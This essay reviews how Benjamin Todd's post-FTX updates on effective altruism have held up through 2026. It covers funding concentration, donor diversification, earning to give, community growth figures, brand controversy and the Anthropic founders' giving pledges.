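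Open Philanthropy estimated that about 45% of recent longtermist grants would fall below its new funding bar. Projects that were barely worth funding in 2022 should therefore no longer receive money, and Todd applied this reasoning to community building as well. The higher bar also meant that each donation from the remaining donors achieved more.

The bar for funding has since fallen. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has lowered its threshold from 2,000 times its benchmark to 1,000 times, and GiveWell has gone from eight times its own benchmark to six, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026). In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), Jeff Kaufman, a long-standing EA donor, had already argued that if a lot of new money is coming, a donation made now will probably achieve more than one made in a few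 years, so he thought he should give more that year.

Todd did not think FTX implied much about moderate earning to give, such as a software engineer donating part of a salary, and he thought such donations were now worth more. He became more sceptical of encouraging people to aim to become billionaires, because doing so is more likely to attract dangerous maximisers, gives one person a lot of influence and now has a bad track record. In 2021 he had called FTX's success "arguably a huge vindication" of earning to give. Both the good and the bad track record come from one company, so his other two reasons are stronger.

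### One billionaire and 5,000 engineers

Todd already favoured a wider range of funders, and he saw FTX as little new evidence that EA should rely less on billionaires. He thought the hard part was getting those other funders. He wrote that one billionaire is worth about 5,000 Google engineers who each give away 30% of their income, "and that's more people than the entire community". One commenter said this had made them realise how hard it would be to diversify.

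The comparison needs some correcting. If an engineer earns $200,000 and gives $60,000 a year for 20 years, those donations have a present value of about $815,000 at a 4% discount rate. The donations of 5,000 such engineers are therefore worth about $4 billion, and a person with exactly $1 billion could match about 1,200 of them. For Todd's figure of 5,000 to hold for $1 billion, the engineers would have to earn only about $49,000 each and still give 30%, or give about 7% of $200,000.

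Todd's 2021 article put the community at about 7,400 active members, of whom 2,600 were committed. The figure of 5,000 falls between the two.

His practical point still holds, because the large donors EA actually had were worth much more than $1 billion. By the same method, the $22.5 billion he attributed to Moskovitz and Tuna equals nearly 28,000 engineers. EA had 7,400 active members, with an average age of about 29, and few of them can have been giving $60,000 a year.

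But this shows only that most of the money will come from rich people, not that it must come from one or two of them. If a charity's only donor has a 10% chance of failing, the charity has a 10% chance of losing everything. With five equal donors who each carry the same risk independently, the expected loss is the same, but the chance of losing everything is one in 100,000. Todd lists among his errors that he underestimated the chance that a huge donor would go to zero. That makes having more donors more valuable than he had thought, so FTX should have changed his view on this question at least somewhat.

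CEA has gone further than Todd. In its strategy for 2025 and 2026, Zach Robinson, by then its chief executive, and his chief of staff call funding concentration and brand EA's two biggest bottlenecks. They are grateful for Open Philanthropy but call "single points of failure" a huge risk. Many organisations, including CEA, had never learned to raise money because they could always ask Open Philanthropy or FTX. Ordinary donors had also lost prestige, partly because people in the FTX years joked that money was practically infinite.

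Robinson doubts that CEA can do much about this dependence, since it has little fundraising experience. CEA has since acquired Effective Altruism Funds, according to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, but figures on giving pledges support Todd's view that small donors can't replace large ones. Between April and December 2024, 203 people took a pledge at CEA's conferences, and Giving What We Can expects them to donate $9.8 million over their lifetimes. Coefficient Giving directed about that much every four days in 2025.

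### Who decides what people work on

Some critics wanted the community to have more say over grants. Todd replied that this would have made little difference to the fraud, and that FTX's own Future Fund had been the strongest promoter of decentralised grantmaking. He would welcome more experiments with it for other reasons. He is right about the fraud, but preventing fraud is an odd test for the proposal. The usual complaint about rich donors is that they decide what everyone else works on, and voting on grants might reduce that influence.

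Todd did not think Bankman-Fried had much influence on which causes EAs considered most important, because the Future Fund mainly supported causes that already had backing. A commenter replied that readily available longtermist funding had still drawn people into longtermist work, and quoted Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities, who had found it easier to get funding for his 20th-best longtermist idea than for his third-best idea in animal welfare or global poverty. Todd basically agreed. He said Bankman-Fried had changed what people could get paid to do, which might have lasting effects on the community, but he saw no good way to avoid this while some people have so much more money than others.

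The prospect of new money from AI companies has revived the worry. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, an EA Forum post from December 2025, says the community had only just begun to come to terms with how sudden wealth was affecting it when FTX collapsed.

### The money in late 2026

Coefficient Giving still dominates effective altruism funding. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, over twice as much as those donors gave the year before. This is progress, but the couple behind Good Ventures still supplied most of the money. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* roughly estimates that Coefficient will give about $1.2 billion of the $1.6 billion that philanthropists donate to AI safety nonprofits in 2026.

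The donors most likely to rival Moskovitz and Tuna are the people who own Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that valuation. Employees have pledged about $23 billion, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion. Anthropic has also put shares worth about $74 billion into a Public Benefit Fund, which it owns.

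Nobody knows how much of this will go to EA's causes. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many of the founders and staff have close ties to EA, but Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela have distanced themselves from it. Anthropic's filing calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) explains that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November.

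Forecasters could easily repeat Todd's mistakes here. Transformer valued the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion before the flotation, so going from that figure to $112 billion means extrapolating from a boom. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. The pledges and the company's match would also fall together, because they are all in Anthropic stock.

Dividing $112 billion by two or three, as Todd would have done with EA's portfolio in 2021, leaves $37 billion to $56 billion. The LessWrong post's guess is that only 17% of the founders' holdings will go to good AI safety work. That is about $24 billion at the flotation price. After the same discount, it is $8 billion to $12 billion, which is less than Todd once expected from FTX. The guess leaves out global health and animal welfare, and its author tells readers not to defer to it.

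Matt Reardon, who has worked as an adviser at 80,000 Hours, was much more optimistic in March 2026. He wrote that he was catching "glimpses of 2022", with another successful start-up whose founders had promised to give away most of their wealth, and predicted that EA would flourish openly within a few years. He conceded in a footnote that people feared an AI bubble, as they had feared a crypto bubble in 2022.

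One reader objected that funding for causes other than AI had dried up. Another answered that Coefficient had raised its 2026 funding for GiveWell from $100 million to $275 million. The same reader added that Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, had moved $140 million in 2024, up from $25 million in 2022. The first reader admitted overstating the point. In July, Coefficient gave GiveWell $1 billion.

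More money may not reduce dependence, because new donors may give it to the existing grantmakers. Jack Lewars, who advises rich donors and acknowledges the conflict of interest, argues against giving it to them in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026). Lewars doubts that Coefficient and GiveWell can more than double their grants in a year, which would cap them at about $2.8 billion. Anything beyond that would go unspent, much like Todd's funding overhang. Lewars also doesn't count GiveWell as a real counterweight, because so much of its money comes from Coefficient.

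He takes most seriously the objection that more funders means more chances for someone to back a harmful project. Suppose each funder independently approves 5% of harmful projects and rejects 30% of good ones. Going from one funder to two raises the share of harmful projects that get funded from 5% to about 10%, and cuts the share of good projects that go unfunded from 30% to 9%. With ten funders, almost every good project gets funded, but so do 40% of the harmful ones. Real funders share many blind spots, so both effects would be weaker. Still, the second funder brings most of the benefit, which fits Lewars's case for only a handful of large funders.

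Jacob Davis thinks the problem is who receives the money. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), he argues that EA has become an insular subculture around the tech industry, and that AI safety funding mostly pays for EA members' conferences, think tanks and fellowships. He counts roughly $840 million in grants from Coefficient in 2025, with about $490 million going to long-term risks and about $150 million to global health. His total is lower than Coefficient's own, so the proportions are approximate.

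These figures show which causes Coefficient favoured, but not how much of the money went to EAs. They also predate the gift to GiveWell, which is larger than all the 2025 grants he counted. Davis's argument about insularity is stronger. Many EAs now depend on Coefficient for their careers, which may make it as hard to criticise as FTX was. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?"

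## Whether to grow the community and carry its name

In update 13, Todd lowers his estimate of how much good community building does for its cost. By community building he means recruiting people into EA and keeping them involved, not spreading particular ideas or building an academic field. He is no longer sure that EA, even with plenty of money, should spend much of it on recruitment.

Part of this follows from his earlier updates, since a community with more dangerous people, less competence and less trust will achieve less. A damaged brand and low morale also make recruiting harder, and past recruiting now looks much less worthwhile. When he drafted the post in January 2023, he doubted that effective altruists could get through a scandal without severe infighting, and worried that many people found the community unpleasant.

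Some of this counts FTX twice. Past recruiting looks bad largely because of FTX, and Todd has already used FTX to raise his estimate of how many recruits are dangerous. The other harms are separate, even if the FTX fraud caused most of them.

If 1% of recruits are dangerous, recruiting does more harm than good only if a dangerous recruit does over 99 times as much harm as an ordinary one does good. Bankman-Fried almost certainly did that much harm, but very few reckless people ever control billions of dollars of other people's money. The danger is therefore a better argument for guarding powerful positions than for recruiting fewer people.

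Todd concluded that funders should cut growth projects that had been borderline before. Because the funding bar had also risen, he thought it plausible that 50% or more of the efforts funded in 2022 no longer merited support. This was a rough guess, and a commenter pointing out a typo quoted the sentence with 70% instead. Todd made an exception for some efforts to improve EA's culture, and he did not rule out that a community built around doing good could work.

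In 2024 CEA put growth aside and cut its spending by $5.9 million, or 24%, with much of the saving coming from cheaper conferences. Its chief executive and chief of staff, Zach and Oscar, report that its key metrics fell by a smaller percentage. This fits Todd's view that some of the spending had achieved little, though nobody knows what a 50% cut would have done.

### Stepping back from the name

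Todd also saw less value in affiliating with EA (update 14). He had not expected such a strong "pile on" after FTX, when critics raised many other issues and the scandal hurt the reputations of people who had nothing to do with it. He was now more inclined to write about specific causes, such as AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), or about broader subjects, such as how to have a satisfying career. He thought 80,000 Hours might develop its own identity and send more people to communities focused on particular causes. When promoting EA itself, he wanted to talk about useful ideas and concrete projects instead of individuals, especially billionaires (update 22).

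In update 15, Todd wrote that he had always been "queasy" about EA as an identity and now preferred to treat it as a set of ideas and values within an otherwise normal life. People find it hard to criticise a movement when their friends and income come from it. He became warier of living in an EA group house, of moving to a hub such as the San Francisco Bay Area without other connections there, and of having only skills that EA organisations would pay for, and especially of doing several of these at once. He said in the comments that almost his entire social life was by then with people outside EA.

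FTX is a good example of what worried him. The Ringer's *The Philosophy of SBF* (2026) recounts that Bankman-Fried's associates included childhood friends and Caroline Ellison, whom he dated on and off.

The commenter who had defended EA's practical project also thought that dissociating from EA would make matters worse. Todd had warned that a bad brand could start a spiral of decline, and people who stop crediting EA for their good work would contribute to it. The commenter planned to keep using the name where appropriate. Todd accepted that dissociating had significant costs, which people had to weigh against the benefits.

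The commenter had found a real collective-action problem. An organisation that drops the name protects its own reputation but harms those who keep it. Dissociation could also defeat Todd's purpose. If ten people in a community of 1,000 are dangerous and 400 harmless people leave to protect their reputations, the dangerous share rises from 1% to 1.7%. Todd had suggested that a strong reaction to FTX might lower the share, but reckless people seem unlikely to be the first to leave over a bad reputation.

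Another commenter supported Todd from experience, saying that sending people to 80,000 Hours for career advice doesn't alarm them, but urging them to join a community can sound cultish.

### One movement or several

Todd was unsure whether EA should become more centralised (update 17). He saw more need for people with clear responsibility for coordination, since responsibility had been too diffuse and information had flowed poorly. But sharing one brand and identity now seemed worse to him. He particularly disliked the existing arrangement, in which people felt EA represented them although it had no formal membership and nobody controlled it.

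MacAskill reached much the same diagnosis later in 2023, writing that EA was in "the worst of both worlds". It looked to some people like a single organisation but lacked the coordination of one. It had no chief executive and nobody owned the name, though Open Philanthropy supplied about 70% of the money for movement building and Effective Ventures housed most of the work. MacAskill described EA as a "do-ocracy", in which things happen because somebody decides to do them. As a result, when something goes wrong, often nobody was formally responsible for preventing it.

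Todd saw good arguments for and against central coordination. A harmful project can damage everyone's reputation, and without coordination, whoever is most optimistic about it will go ahead, just as having more funders creates more chances for a bad grant. But people working in a particular country or cause know its circumstances better than a central office does, and competition can improve organisations.

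On balance, MacAskill leaned towards decentralising, and suggested that CEA might change its name or partly dissolve. He also wanted a team to monitor major risks to EA, which would be a central function. He planned to step down from the board of Effective Ventures' British charity and to distance himself from the idea that he was "the face" of EA.

One critic replied that power was already concentrated in a very small group, which held an invitation-only leaders' forum. Another commenter answered that Open Philanthropy did not dictate decisions and EA organisations made their own plans. Both could be right, since applicants can base their own plans on guesses about what a dominant funder wants.

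Effective Ventures did break up, and by early 2026 CEA was the last project left inside it. Zach and Oscar, however, chose to keep CEA together under its old name and to take more responsibility for EA as a whole, which they call "stewardship" and distinguish from ownership. This gives Todd some of the coordination he wanted, but it also ties CEA more closely to the shared brand he had doubts about.

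### Did the community shrink?

Todd thought membership had grown by 20% to 60% in 2022 and expected slower growth in 2023. Much of the earlier growth had come through personal connections, which he thought were sensitive to good publicity, and there was less money for outreach. He also saw a decent chance that a wave of people would leave. He "wouldn't be shocked" if the community were smaller in a couple of years, but thought its long-term growth of 10% to 30% a year would probably continue after the next year or two.

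Todd's early evidence was encouraging, since 80,000 Hours' metrics and conference applications seemed unaffected. Giving What We Can pledges were down, which he attributed largely to a cancelled pledge drive. A commenter replied that the cancelled drive would not explain low figures in February and March, and Todd conceded that those figures were worse than he had expected.

AnonymousEAForumAccount (2023) collected the public figures in *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* that October, and most had worsened since the collapse. The EA Newsletter had gained an average of 289 subscribers a month between June 2020 and the collapse, then lost 153 a month until September 2023. New pledges fell by about 70%. The number of donors to EA Funds had grown every year since 2017, but at the start of 2023 it was about 10% lower than a year earlier, and by September it was 20% lower. Todd was not alone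 in wanting to step back, as 38% of respondents to the December 2022 community survey said the crisis had made them less likely to associate with EA.

80,000 Hours did better. Bella, who worked on its outreach, replied that several of its metrics had dipped in the first half of 2023 but recovered by the third quarter. These metrics depended heavily on marketing, on which the charity had spent little in late 2022. She thought EA was returning to a normal rate of growth after an exceptional few months.

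AnonymousEAForumAccount disagreed, arguing that a newsletter that goes from years of steady gains to steady losses has not returned to normal. Another commenter, Jason, added that public interest in AI risks had surged in 2023, which should have helped EA. Similarly, a company is doing badly if its shares stay flat while its industry rises by 35%. This reading of the newsletter and donor figures seems right to me, though 80,000 Hours is an important exception.

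It is much harder to say how much of the damage came from lost reputation and how much from lost money, because the collapse hurt EA's reputation, interrupted its advertising and made some of its donors poorer. Luke Freeman, who ran Giving What We Can, thought FTX had hurt EA more than most members recognised, but that the October figures overstated the harm. Effective Ventures' board had told his team to pause its campaigns during the crisis, and falling technology and crypto markets had been reducing large donations since early 2022. He also found that committed donors had become less willing to recommend the pledge to others, which does look like an effect of lost reputation.

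Even the separate measures are not fully independent. The newsletter recruits many of its subscribers through EA's introductory web page, so fewer visits to the page would mean fewer subscribers. AnonymousEAForumAccount suggested looking at unsubscriptions and new subscriptions separately, because a rise in unsubscriptions would point to disillusionment, while a fall in new subscriptions could more easily reflect reduced outreach. The publicly available figures gave only the net change in subscribers.

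### The recovery, and what CEA counts

The Centre for Effective Altruism (2026) reports that engagement with its programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20% to 25% in 2025, above its target of 7.5% to 10%. Its spending rose by only 0.4% like for like, and newsletter subscriptions were growing again.

CEA measures participation in its programmes, not membership of EA. The broadest group it tracks, people "exploring" EA, grew from about 47,000 to 58,000, but anyone who viewed three pages of its website in a year could qualify. The number of such visitors rose by about 9,200 in a year when CEA redesigned the site. CEA also ran nine of its smaller "Summit" conferences instead of three, so more people attended one.

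Its other figures are more informative about the existing community. The number of people logging in to the EA Forum rose by 1%, and the number who read it heavily and also posted or commented did not rise. Attendance at EA Global, the main conference series, rose by 28%, to 2,943. This is better evidence of growth, because CEA selects the participants and says it did not lower its standards. But none of these figures would show whether longer-standing members were leaving. CEA counts a newcomer who attends one event, but it counts someone who has given away 10% of their income for a decade only if they also use a CEA programme.

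With that caveat, Todd's forecasts look reasonably good. Zach and Oscar wrote in 2025 that EA might have shrunk since its FTX-era peak but was still larger than in 2021. Growth then returned near the end of Todd's range of one or two years. If "moderate" declines meant 10% a year, two years of decline followed by 22% growth would leave participation almost where it began. The recovery also followed CEA's first concerted effort at growth since FTX, so the old trend did not resume by itself.

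### Growth and open inquiry

Zach and Oscar want EA to grow because more people would then use its principles in their careers and donations. They also think growth would clearly signal to funders and potential members that EA had recovered, and they call it "Community Building 101".

hbesceli thinks growth is what start-ups care about, and that few other communities focus on it. The worry is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. hbesceli managed CEA's grants to local groups from 2018 to 2021, and judged the groups mainly by whether members had gone on to jobs that looked impactful. Organisers often gave members career advice, so their own funding could depend on what the members decided. hbesceli now considers this a mistake, and would be wary of a university careers adviser in the same position.

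The second part of the argument is that people who share EA's principles but not its usual conclusions tend to feel less welcome and gradually leave. Recruiters with targets will make this worse, because it is easier to engage people who already agree with those conclusions. On this account, the community has settled the answer before newcomers arrive, even though its members like to describe EA as a question about how to do the most good.

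Jessica McCurdy, who leads CEA's growth work, replied that a question helps no one unless people act on it, and that CEA needs metrics to see whether they are acting. She asked for evidence of where CEA's work was harming the community. Tristan Katz compared organisers to science teachers, who can explain how a cell works while encouraging students to question things. When another commenter asked whether EA's answers were as secure as cell biology, Katz switched his comparison to economics or conservation biology.

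hbesceli says growth is good only if EA is functioning well. Richard Chappell argued that if it is, giving up growth would be a huge loss, which I think is the best point in CEA's favour. Arden Koehler, a long-standing member, did not recognise the dying movement that hbesceli described. In her experience, older members used the forum and local groups less, but they still worked on important problems and talked with one another about how to do good.

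hbesceli's evidence that EA is dying comes largely from acquaintances and an old Twitter poll, and is fairly weak. The account of the grants is much stronger, because it describes an incentive that really existed, although hbesceli admits that its effects are hard to measure. The problem could easily return. The Centre for Effective Altruism plans more ambitious growth from 2027, with most emphasis on people in the later stages of engagement, and its most advanced category consists of people in recognisably high-impact jobs. CEA could go on counting those people while making sure that no organiser's funding depends on what individual members choose.

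MacAskill (2025) took a middle position in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. He welcomed the return of growth but thought improving EA's culture was now worth more than additional growth. Recruitment takes years to produce results, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, may arrive sooner. He also expected a lot more money and labour to arrive anyway, which makes it more important to use them well.

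### A controversial brand

Todd predicted in update 11 that EA and longtermism would remain controversial for some time among journalists and public intellectuals. Most of the public had never heard of EA, but he thought there was a good chance its reputation would keep getting worse as the television dramas about FTX came out. He concluded that groups that wanted a sensible or broadly appealing image should distance themselves from it. A commenter asked which brands had survived scandals better. Todd had no full answer, but said the damage was mainly among "the chattering classes".

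So far the wider public has not turned against EA. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), attitudes among those who knew of EA were largely positive and similar to the year before. CEA says its own work on the brand outside the community had not yet had much effect. It had wanted seven communications staff by the end of 2025 but had three.

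Rethink's research also found that people who had not heard of EA and then read a description of it were more positive about it than people who had already come across it. The two groups differ in other ways, so this does not prove that learning about EA puts people off, but it is a reason not to assume that more publicity will help.

Netflix released *The Altruists*, an eight-part drama about Bankman-Fried and Ellison, in November 2026, and Amazon scheduled a documentary for the end of that month. The Ringer says both try to explain FTX through its roots in EA. However, Berman (2026), in *'The Altruists' Review*, describes the Netflix series as a "bizarre retelling" in which a toxic romance dooms the company. Viewers may blame the relationship more than the philosophy. The 2025 survey came too early to measure the effect of either programme, so Todd's prediction about television remains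 untested.

MacAskill agrees that EA will be controversial, and not only because of FTX. He also points to hostility from the left over its billionaires, from the right over a Californian AI safety bill, and from the technology industry over OpenAI's brief dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman. But he sees this unavoidable controversy as a reason for EA's members to drop the "PR mentality" they adopted after FTX and argue openly for what they believe is true and important.

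The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A biosecurity charity that needs to work with governments of every party has good reason to avoid a controversial label, while a philosopher arguing for an unpopular idea has much less to lose by carrying one. Todd had allowed for this when he suggested that EA could stay "weirder and niche" while other groups found their own brands.

### What Todd did next

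In later forum replies, Todd gave another reason for caution about growth that would apply even if FTX had never happened. The first 100 members of a movement can take the 100 best opportunities, so later members have to take worse ones. He recalled that EA leaders typically expected ten times the resources to produce about three times the impact. 80,000 Hours had often assumed that tripling its own inputs would double its results.

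If impact grows as a fixed power of resources, these estimates imply exponents of about 0.48 and 0.63. If participation is also a fair measure of resources, growth of 20% to 25%, such as CEA reported, would raise impact by roughly 9% to 15%. Ben West, whose analysis Todd was answering, doubted that returns fall so quickly.

Todd added that coordination gets harder as groups grow. Two people can choose a restaurant more easily than ten, and a movement can no longer rely on personal acquaintance when it grows from under 1,000 people to 10,000. Even so, he did not think the possibility of scandals meant EA should never grow. He found it more persuasive that EA should first reform and improve its communications, or that other movements deserved growth more.

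By 2025 AI had become the main consideration. Todd wrote that many people in EA should reassess their plans because powerful AI now seemed likely to arrive sooner, and that general EA movement building "looks less attractive relative to direct AI work". He still thought that slower investments, such as building skills, organisations or movements, could multiply some people's later influence about tenfold. At the time, he was writing a guide for 80,000 Hours on how to help make AI go well, aimed at new audiences.

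Todd's book *80,000 Hours* followed in May 2026. The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* describes it as a new edition, "fully re-written for the modern AI moment", of a book first published ten years earlier. In its description of the book, Penguin promises a "fulfilling, AI-proof career". When 80,000 Hours (2026) interviewed him that month, it asked why anyone should follow his advice if the job market was about to collapse.

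This closely matches Todd's plan in update 14 to write more about AI and about satisfying careers in general. FTX may have encouraged the change, but he had already been writing about careers for years, and the speed of AI progress would probably have drawn him towards AI anyway. He still discusses EA's older ideas too. In a 2026 interview published by the Hoover Institution, he and the economist Russ Roberts debated why most people won't give up 10% of their income to save lives abroad.
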